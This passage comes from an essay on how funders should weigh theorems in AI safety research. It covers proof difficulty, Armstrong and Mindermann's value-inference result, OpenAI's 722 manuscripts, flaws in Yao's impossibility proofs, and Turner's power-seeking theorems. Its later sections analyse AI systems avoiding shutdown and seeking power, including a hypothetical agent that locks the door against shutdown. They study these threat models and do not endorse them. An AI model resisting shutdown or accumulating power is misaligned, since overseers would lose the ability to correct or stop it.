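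The ten signatories thought that reviewers undervalue conceptual contributions because good ones soon seem obvious. Once experts have absorbed an idea, they forget that they once lacked it. A reviewer who wants to dismiss a paper as obvious should therefore have to answer the question "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" The signatories asked committees to make a conscious effort to notice conceptual work, and said that the committee for that year's STOC, one of the field's two leading conferences, had already done so.

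Some commenters described experiences that fitted the complaint. Daniel Golovin said that after conferences narrowly rejected papers of his, he improved the results, simplified the proofs and submitted to conferences of equal or lower prestige, where the reviews were far less favourable. The new reviewers may just have had different tastes, but the same thing would happen if reviewers judged a result by the difficulty of its proof. Greg Kuperberg said they might do so because a reviewer who has never worked on a problem can't easily tell how hard it is. The reviewer's first impression therefore comes from the proof, and a long paper can make the result look harder than it was.

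Henry Cohn saw no compelling evidence that committees undervalued concepts. He pointed to the basic ideas of 1980s cryptography, which are simple, though experts know they have to teach them carefully. He suggested that when experts call an idea obvious, they often mean that other researchers were already thinking along similar lines. Aaronson replied that committees had several times rejected one of that decade's great cryptography papers, which introduced zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

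People who were around then remembered those rejections differently. Goldreich said committees had turned the paper down three times for no good reason, although its basic concepts were there from the first version. Paul Beame recalled that the rejected versions lacked a central notion that was not easy to get right. Cohn guessed that the referees had understood the concepts but did not expect them to lead to anything important. If he was right, the referees misjudged the paper's relevance, and they would still have rejected it if they had valued simplicity more.

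Cohn did agree that people in his area too often treated overcoming technical difficulties as a goal in itself, and he would have limited the complaint to that. Gil Kalai disagreed, calling overcoming such difficulties "a worthwhile goal in itself and a badge of honor". His best example was smoothed analysis, a way of measuring how long an algorithm takes after slight random changes to its input. Kalai thought the concept was a fine achievement on its own, but that the paper introducing it was great because Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng also used it to prove a difficult theorem. The theorem showed that the new definition could be put to use, which a definition alone can't show.

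Salil Vadhan, one of the ten, conceded that they had impressions but no statistics. He said they had wanted to start a discussion, not to call for a change in official policy.

A commenter named Piotr argued that reviewers could favor hard proofs without confusing difficulty with value. It is hard to tell whether a new model will matter, but easy to see what a paper has achieved if it solves a known open problem. Submissions to the leading conferences had risen sharply over the previous decade, while the number of accepted papers had stayed level or fallen, so committees chose the safer papers. Aaronson agreed that this was a large part of the problem and suggested accepting 100 or 120 papers instead of about 80. A funder with little money has the same reason to prefer hard proofs, even if it knows that difficulty is not evidence of relevance.

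Six of the ten signatories then helped to start a new conference, Innovations in Computer Science (ICS), as members of its 14-person steering committee. According to the conference's website, *Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science*, Andrew Yao initiated the series in 2010, and it took its present name, usually shortened to ITCS, in 2012. Goldreich (2009), in *Innovations in Computer Science (ICS)*, promised that the conference would not judge research "solely or mainly based on its perceived technical difficulty". He still wanted ideas to come with proofs, because he thought a conceptual message with no technical details fell outside science. He also allowed that the message could itself be technical, such as a new method of proof. The founding of ITCS shows that senior theorists took the complaint seriously, but not that the older conferences had been choosing papers badly.

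### A theorem with a very short proof

One proposal for giving an AI system human values is to let it infer them from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants. The proof of their first theorem, which they labelled "trivial", is two sentences long.

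They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner is the rule that turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R fit π if p(R) = π.

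Suppose that Maria always takes the train to work and never the bus. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for train | Reward for bus | What Maria does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Takes the train |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the train |
| Indifferent: picks the train whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Takes the train |

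Maria might take the train because she likes it. She might hate it and always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she might not care and take it out of habit. An AI system designed to help her would buy a train ticket under the first explanation and a bus ticket under the second.

The general proof uses an indifferent planner, which can be defined for any policy and produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. This planner fits the policy when paired with any reward function, so observing behaviour rules out no reward functions.

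More believable planners have the same problem. Let p be a realistic planner with ordinary human biases, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function R the way p treats −R. Then −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R. So for every plausible account of what a person wants, an account with all the wants reversed fits the same behaviour.

Watching Maria for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. This is harmless if the aim is only to predict, but not if an AI system is acting on someone's behalf. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any course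 of action the system takes, there is a reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible outcome is at least half the largest shortfall there could be.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this method is not enough for an AI system. They measured something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

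Suppose the shortest program for Maria's true planner and reward function has 1,000,000 characters. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her whole policy, and a little more code turns that policy into an indifferent planner. If the extra steps take 200 characters, this false explanation needs at most 1,000,200 characters. Reversing the signs of the true planner and reward function also takes little code, so the mirror-image explanation is about as simple as the true one. The argument holds only if the programming language can express these steps briefly. One could contrive a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it.

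The argument shows that false explanations are close to the simplest possible. The true one could still be slightly simpler, in which case always choosing the shortest program would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann gave reasons to think it isn't, but no proof. A true account of a person has to specify exactly how strong each bias is, and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, both between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a reasonable account contains a lot of information beyond the behaviour itself and is therefore more complex than the false ones. This is the most worrying claim in the paper, but they called it a conjecture, and only the easy theorem is proved.

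Three reviewers for NeurIPS (2018), a leading machine learning conference, disagreed about the paper's value in their published reports. One called its quality, originality and significance excellent. Another doubted that it would have much impact, because it offered few solutions and no experiments with people, and because existing methods worked well enough despite the known ambiguity. The third said the early part of the paper had taken little work to adapt from Everitt and colleagues, and found one of the results on simplicity "not very impressive" because it would show little if a certain constant was large. But this reviewer also called the idea that simplicity does not solve the problem "a novel and important insight". The reviewer wanted better support for the argument, but did not treat the ease of the early part as a reason to dismiss the idea.

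### What modest assumptions can restore

Armstrong and Mindermann remained hopeful. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and hoped that a small set of them would let a program learn the rest from data. In Maria's case, assuming that people usually choose what they want is enough to rule out the anti-rational explanation. One method they found promising starts by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors, then adjusts for a person's systematic mistakes.

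Knowing that someone is rational is not always enough to infer what they want, as their poker example shows. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. If she wants money, she has concluded that Bob probably doesn't have the cards. If she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him with a big win, she has concluded from his confidence that he does. Her call is rational in both cases, given her estimate of his hand, but the rewards are exact opposites. Another person could normally work out her motive by watching her play when she already knew Bob's cards, but only because people bring many assumptions of their own to such judgements.

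The theorem still rules out the plan of collecting enough data about human behaviour and letting a powerful learning system discover what people want without assuming anything about how they choose. A twenty-page proof of the same theorem would rule out the same plan. More data or computing power would not make the plan work, and adding a general preference for simplicity does not guarantee success. Someone has to supply the assumptions, and a system given wrong ones may become confident about the wrong values.

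### When a funder should care about difficulty

A theorem's relevance depends on its assumptions and conclusion, and a harder proof changes neither. A funder judging a finished result therefore has little reason to consider how hard it was to prove. But most grants pay for future work, which depends on the researchers' skill. A hard proof is good evidence that someone can solve other hard problems, although this evidence gets weaker as AI systems learn to prove theorems. A hard proof is much weaker evidence that they will choose the right problems, which was the main thing Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted about MIRI.

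A hard proof can also contain a method that other people can use. Beame thought such a method was a legitimate reason to accept a paper, but said committees often mistook technical sophistication for technical novelty. A funder can ask reviewers which part of the proof would help with a different problem. If they can't name a part, the difficulty shows only that the author is skilled.

Difficulty matters most when a funder already has good reason to think a problem is relevant and many capable people have tried to solve it. Their failures suggest that the problem won't easily be solved without the grant. Thorup had problems like this in mind when he argued that some classic questions in computer science had proved relevant over a long time. Few formal problems in AI safety have such a history. If only a handful of people have tried to solve a problem, the lack of a solution is weak evidence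 that it is hard.

For a new definition or a short impossibility proof, the question in the 2008 statement is more useful than an estimate of how many months the work would take. The third NeurIPS reviewer's comments on Armstrong and Mindermann's paper are an example. The reviewer thought their early result was already known from Everitt and colleagues, but that their point about simplicity was new. However, a new result may still not be relevant. The reviewer who doubted the paper's impact also thought it was somewhat original.

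## Does the number of theorems show progress?

Theorems have no standard size, so their number depends heavily on how people divide up and word what they know. A group with twenty theorems may seem to have achieved more than a group with two even if it hasn't. A funder can count theorems from a list of publications, which takes even less expertise than judging how hard they were to prove.

### One fact, a hundred theorems

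The sum of two even numbers is even, because the numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and they add up to 2(a + b), which is another multiple of 2. The same argument works for three even numbers, and for four. Someone who continues up to 101 even numbers has proved a hundred different theorems, but every proof uses the same idea as the first.

Restating every theorem in terms of remainders doubles the list (if several numbers each leave remainder 0 when divided by 2, so does their sum). Replacing 2 with 3 adds another hundred theorems, and so does replacing it with 4. Then someone notices that any sum of multiples of k is a multiple of k, for any k and any number of terms. This theorem replaces the whole list, so the count falls from several hundred to one even though understanding has improved.

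A steady supply of theorems still shows a funder that a group is active and has found definitions it can prove things about. Many informal questions about AI safety never get such definitions. A series of theorems that use one another shows more, since somebody found the earlier ones worth building on. MIRI's two unimpressive papers from 2016 were valuable in this way, because the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. But a reader has to check who used which result to learn this, as two papers that led nowhere would have added just as much to the count.

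### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), denied that mathematicians are trying to meet an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He judged their success by whether their work helped people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He compared counting theorems to a mistake people make when they first use computers. They print out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then realise that they wanted understanding rather than a list.

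Thurston gave an example from his own career. As a young man, he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought there were still interesting questions to answer. He blamed the decline on his papers, which were hard to learn from without a background that few readers shared, and on a system of credit that left newcomers with little to gain. Judged by the number of theorems, the field would have seemed to be doing very well in those years.

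Thurston was also defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called him "a mathematician of extraordinary power" who should be careful about assuming that other people needed only what he needed. Their warning is reasonable, because people can feel they understand something when they don't, and a careful proof helps to catch the mistake. Thurston agreed and said explicitly that he did not want to weaken the standard of proof, but he objected to giving credit for little besides theorems.

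How far his measure applies to AI safety depends on what the theory is for. A theory meant to clear up a confused concept is useful only if it improves people's understanding. If the aim is instead to prove that a particular system has a safety property, a proof that nobody can follow might be good enough, as long as people understand exactly what it proves.

### Theorems as decoration

Some theorems add to a paper's authority without supporting its main claim. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer called this kind of problem "mathiness". Such writing mixes words and symbols but connects them so loosely that readers can think the symbols establish a broader claim that is made only in words.

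A new theorem can raise the count while adding very little to the case for a method. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives an example from the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. That paper included a theorem about convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found a mistake in the proof, and people kept using Adam because it worked.

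### What 722 manuscripts amount to

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a single unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems as part of an evaluation, and the average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The number of achievements is therefore 722 or 372, depending on whether one counts manuscripts or families.

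The results also vary greatly in importance. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. If correct, that proof could easily matter more than hundreds of the other manuscripts.

Some of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released rely on the same construction, so one error can invalidate several of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew three because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, some to repair proofs or correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*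 (2026). It had warned from the start that results without a machine-checked proof might contain errors. Seven weeks after the release, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

Mathematicians who looked at the manuscripts disagreed about them. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why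 OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor.

Proofs had suddenly become easy to produce, but people who could read and judge them were still scarce. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, at about 40 pages, overwhelming. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported doubts about whether the solutions were clear enough for anyone to build on. Questions may be getting easier to produce as well. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had generated some of the problems itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when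 Scientific American asked about this. Thurston had written that even if one person could prove every theorem a field was heading towards, the theorems would be wasted if nobody else learned them, and the same now applies to one model.

Two earlier episodes show how a count can mislead even when the proofs are correct. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed, which was useful but added no new theorems. In August 2026 the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with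 a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that every result came with a machine-checkable formal proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Machine checking can't reveal this, because it tests whether a proof is correct, not where its ideas came from.

### What a proof assistant certifies

To use Lean, a person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the definitions and any axioms the proof uses. The kernel would reject an argument broken by a sign error, which a tired referee might miss.

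Readers still need to check what a proof assumes and how its terms are defined. Lean lets an author fill an unfinished step with the word "sorry", or add a new axiom and reason from it. Software can list every such gap and axiom, so these are fairly easy to find. A bad definition is harder to notice, because Lean doesn't check whether a definition matches the usual meaning of its name. Suppose someone types 3 instead of 2, and so defines an even number as a multiple of 3. Lean will accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, because the sum of two multiples of 3 is a multiple of 3.

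Anyone who tried the number 4 would discover this mistake. "Safe" and "aligned" have no agreed test cases like that. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers had none. Ten verified theorems about alignment could therefore be about ten different things, and a funder would learn very little from counting them. Thurston thought good formal definitions were hard to find even in established mathematics, where people have had much longer to argue about them.

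### An impossibility paper written with AI help

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a growing body of formal results on what alignment cannot achieve. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, contributed five "pillars of impossibility", which he called independent proofs that machine learning cannot be made safe. He acknowledged that language models had helped him develop the proofs and said a check of the core theorems in Lean was in progress.

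Yao's geometric theorem concerns ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. It states that the parameter settings that make such a network robustly safe have measure zero among all possible settings. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and measure is a general word for length, area and volume. An infinitely thin line on a dartboard has no area, so a random dart has no chance of landing on it. Yao concluded that looking for a safe system is like trying to hit an infinitely thin target.

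He defined a network as robustly safe if, for every input x and every input x′ within a small distance of x, the output for x′ is not catastrophic. The distance sounds like an extra requirement, but x′ already ranges over every possible input. So the definition only requires that no input ever leads to a catastrophe. This is a sensible meaning of "safe", but with this meaning the theorem is false, as a very small network shows. Suppose it reads a temperature x between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of a motor:

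speed = max(0, w × x + b)

Suppose also that any speed above 100 is catastrophic. If w and b are both between 0 and 10, the speed never goes above 20, so all of those networks are safe. On a graph of w against b, they fill a square with an area of 100, so a randomly chosen point could easily land in it.

Yao misses this partly because the proof uses a different definition of safety. Yao defines a network as safe if every input is at least ε from the boundary where the network's decision changes. This ignores what the decision is, so a network that makes the catastrophic choice for every input would count as safe, because it has no boundary. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change to a safe network's parameters can bring its distance from the boundary below ε. That is impossible if ε is 0.1 and the distance is 0.5. Yao had already stated that the distance changes continuously, so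 a small enough change leaves it close to 0.5.

Yao also claimed that the safe set still has measure zero if some errors are allowed. His argument assumes that every network within a loose error limit is also within a stricter one. This is backwards, like assuming that a student with at most five mistakes has at most one. His own experiment is also evidence against the claim. He sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) fell below his limit of a 1% chance of harm. He presented this as support for the theorem, but random sampling would almost certainly find nothing in a set of measure zero. He also wrote that finding the safe set would take a computer larger than the known universe, but his experiment found a policy within the limit about once in every 270 tries.

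A completed Lean check would have exposed these faulty steps, but not the problem with another of Yao's theorems, which concludes that training will almost never reach a safe policy. Yao derived it from three axioms. One is that training that starts outside the safe set almost never enters it, and the other two ensure that training almost always starts outside. The conclusion follows from the axioms, so a proof assistant could accept it. But people wanted to know whether training behaves like this, and Yao assumed as an axiom that it does. He stated this theorem three times, each under a different number, and a further theorem extends it from one training run to many, much like the sums of even numbers.

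The pillars are also less independent than he claimed. One proof, about learning from limited data, assumes that safe policies have measure zero and cites the geometric theorem as part of the reason. Another result, that safe policies are rare, depends on defining only one possible behaviour as safe. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 65,536 possible rules for answering yes or no, so only one rule in 65,536 is safe under that definition. If safety only meant answering "no" in one particular situation, half of the rules would be safe.

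Yao doesn't say in his acknowledgement which steps came from a language model, and people were writing faulty proofs long before such models existed. One of his theorems also holds up better than the others, and it shows that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe can be extremely hard. Yao took a logical formula and built a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. Checking the policy for every input therefore requires checking that the formula is true in every case, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for all formulas.

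Großmann (2026) cites this theorem in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, but cautions that it describes the worst case and that particular systems may still be easy to check. It is the only one of the fifteen numbered theorems in the main text of Yao's paper that Großmann used. The theorem is also close to an earlier result by Guy Katz and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is hard in the worst case.

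## When does a theorem tell us something about real AI systems?

A proof that an AI system is safe replaces the question of whether the system is safe with the question of whether the proof's assumptions hold for it. This is progress if the assumptions are easier to trust or check than the conclusion. Yao's axiom that training almost never enters the safe set is no easier to trust or check than the conclusion it supports.

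### How much assurance a proof can give

If a system is safe whenever certain assumptions hold, it is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. Allowing for mistakes in the proof:

P(safe) ≥ P(all the assumptions hold and the proof is correct)

An engineer who is 95% confident that everything on the right-hand side is true should be at least 95% confident that the system is safe. If they are only 50% confident, the lower bound is 50%, which doesn't help if tests had already made them 60% confident that the system is safe.

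Proofs about complicated systems need many assumptions, and small doubts about each one add up. The table gives the minimum probability that a theorem's conclusion is true if its assumptions hold or fail independently. The correctness of the proof counts as one of the assumptions.

| Confidence in each assumption | One assumption | Four | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |

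If the failures never coincide, four separate 5% chances of failure could add up to 20%, which makes the floor slightly lower, at 80%.

A theorem's conclusion can still be true when its assumptions fail. Suppose a calculation shows that a bridge will carry ten tonnes if its steel meets a certain grade. If the steel turns out to be worse, the bridge may still carry ten tonnes, but the calculation is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, if a theorem proves that an AI system is safe under assumptions that have a 50% chance of holding, the chance that the system is safe is at least 50%. It is 90% if the system would be safe in 80% of the cases where the assumptions fail, and 55% if it would be safe in only 10% of them. If a theorem instead concludes that a system is dangerous, refuting an assumption removes that reason to worry but doesn't show that the system is safe.

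Many theorems rest on assumptions known to be strictly false, so they guarantee nothing about real systems on their own, but they can still be useful. For example, Pythagoras' theorem assumes a flat surface. A football pitch curves slightly with the Earth, but the theorem still gives its diagonal almost exactly, and people can calculate how small the error is. A theorem about idealised agents needs a similar argument that its conclusion still holds for real systems that only resemble the ideal. Researchers have debated this step in most detail for the power-seeking theorems.

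### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is one of the main reasons people expect advanced AI systems to seek power. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador thought the worry came from projecting human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics.

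Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The reward function here gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards can count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

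Turner and his co-authors defined the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, across many different reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (the most the agent can collect starting from s − the reward of s itself)

The subtraction leaves out the reward the agent gets just for being in its current state. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

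Suppose a robot can turn left and be switched off for good, or turn right into a hallway with two rooms. From the hallway, it must choose one room and stay there. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The power of being switched off is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The power of the hallway is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Now suppose the robot's reward depends only on its final state. It will head for whichever of the three final states has the highest reward. The three rewards come independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the best policy goes right with probability 2/3. With N rooms instead of two, the probability is N/(N + 1), which is 99% for 99 rooms. The robot is more likely to go right because more of the final states are on that side, not because it fears being switched off or wants power for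 its own sake.

By "most", Turner and his co-authors meant most rearrangements of the same rewards, so the theorem does not need random rewards. For example, any three different numbers, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Being switched off gets the 10 in two of them, and a room gets it in the other four. The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one once the states are relabelled. If neither set shares states with the agent's remaining options, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller. Being switched off is a single state that the agent can't leave, so wherever the agent has several other places to end up, most rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding being switched off.

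The paper's title is broader than its theorems. The paper includes an example of an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The result about final states also applies to any single state, so most rearrangements would also lead the robot away from a particular room, or a particular state in which it ruled the world. Turner had already corrected an earlier informal account of his results. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that one relationship he had shown between the two was "a bit tautological", because both sides depended on the same variable.

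### Agents that are not optimal

AI systems rarely find the best possible policy for a complicated task, even when they outperform people. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if rearranging its settings, such as its rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

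Suppose every setting that leads to an outcome in set A can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to set B instead, and that no two settings share any of these rearrangements. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the robot's case, n is 2 because we can swap the reward for being switched off with the reward for either room.

The theorem covers far more than perfect planners. A robot that picks one of the three final states at random goes right two times in three, and so does a robot that always heads for the lowest reward. A robot that turns left whatever its settings are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The result is very general, but this also means that it depends on how many outcomes lie on each side and very little on intelligence.

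The theorem's prediction also depends on whether the settings redirect the system among actions or among outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example, where the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive and the other four actions lead to death. If a system's settings only redirect it among the five actions, settings that lead to death outnumber the others by at least four to one. If they redirect it among the many screens it could reach later, most settings keep it alive. The theorem gives opposite predictions for these two kinds of system, and it doesn't show which kind training produces.

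Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more impressive algorithms would generally be more retargetable, meaning that changing their rewards can direct them to different outcomes. They expected this because retargetability makes a system useful for different tasks. In their example, the older learning method, DQN, never learns to leave the game's first room, so no choice of rewards can send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, which solved the game, can discover much more of it. A method that can explore the next three rooms will stay in the first room for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which earns more reward. Their speculation is plausible, since a system that can't be given new tasks has limited commercial value, but they did not prove it.

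### From every reward function to one trained system

Designers don't choose reward functions at random. If they assigned a reward of 1 to being switched off and 0 to each room, the robot would turn left every time, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and his co-authors acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that didn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replied that this difficulty "must be argued for, not assumed".

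Counting outcomes can also mislead. Suppose the two rooms differ only in the colour of their walls, and colour doesn't affect the designers' reward function. Both rooms then always have the same reward, and the probability of going right falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Adding 97 more rooms in other colours would make no difference. Similarly, almost nothing else on the screen affects a reward for winning a game. Turner and Tadepalli did consider rewards that depend only on the items a player carries. The effect survives in their example because exploring gives the player access to more kinds of item, but it depends on which differences between outcomes can change the reward.

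A trained system may also pursue something other than its reward function. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli cautioned that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A theorem about the best policy for opening chests doesn't describe this agent. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

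The theorems might instead apply to the goals that a system learns. Turner and Tadepalli suggested, also as speculation, that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. But someone still has to work out which goals training is likely to produce. In an online exchange, Jannes Elstner agreed that Turner's theorems only show what happens when someone selects from a range of agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent will probably seek power. Elstner thought that later work by Victoria Krakovna supported the stronger claim more directly.

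To get from the theorems to a prediction about a trained system, at least three more assumptions are needed:

- The system pursues outcomes and doesn't just repeat actions.
- The goals that training might give it are spread fairly evenly over those outcomes.
- Gaining power gives it access to more of the outcomes that its goals can tell apart.

If each of these conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold would be one in eight. Otherwise, the theorems would neither support a prediction of power-seeking nor rule it out.

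Experiments can test these assumptions, but an AI system resisting shutdown would be weak evidence for the theorems. The system might resist because someone had told it to finish a task, or because it had learned from stories about robots that resist shutdown. A more direct test would be to train many copies of a system on different rearrangements of the same rewards, then count how many avoid shutdown in a situation that none of them encountered in training. If shutdown avoidance became more common as the number of available outcomes other than shutdown grew, that would support the theorems' explanation.

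### How much power?

Even a system that seeks power might not seek very much of it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Only the last claim on the list supports a prediction of catastrophe. Turner's theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and a robot can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone.

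Turner and his co-authors did not say they had proved the last claim. They wrote in the first paper that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. Turner and Tadepalli listed cases where their results would not be concerning, such as an AI system whose aims match human interests. But they concluded that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that "tend to seek power over the world". Thorstad's objection is right about that step, which requires much more than the theorems.

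Thorstad also thought that theorists imagine agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. In the 2026 paper he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about how an AI system would act, because a model can give the right reasons and still act differently. He had himself distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation in 2024. His complaint also has less force against the 2022 theorem, which applies to any retargetable decision-maker, however sophisticated its reasoning.

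He also objected that some of the threats in these models have simple technical fixes, so a theorist should show that the danger would persist despite attempts to remove it. This demand is reasonable, but utility indifference also looked like a simple fix for the off-switch problem until researchers worked out what the agent would do when building other machines.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that such an agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping its current desires. Thorstad's account of the results adds a bias towards preserving options. These results give Bostrom some support, but he had also expected agents to acquire resources and improve themselves.

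Gallow later emphasised a result that seems to contradict Turner's. If an agent with random desires chooses a complete plan and sticks to it, then for any two plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one. The robot shows how both results can be true. Its three plans are to be switched off, to enter one room, or to enter the other. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but two of the three begin by turning right. The danger from an AI system with random goals would therefore depend on how many of its possible plans involve taking control from people, and neither proof gives that number.

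In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) took a position between the two sides. He concluded that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth", but might not help much with prediction because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. Turner's definition has a similar difficulty, because the ranking depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one included rewards being switched off, the definition ranks being switched off as the state with the most power.

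The theorems are much more successful as an answer to the critics who attributed resistance to shutdown to human instincts. *Corrigibility* had already shown, with an agent that locked the door, that an agent without those instincts can resist shutdown under one set of payoffs. Turner and his co-authors showed that the incentive doesn't depend on a special choice of payoffs. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether any company would train a system on rearranged rewards.

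### Guaranteed Safe AI

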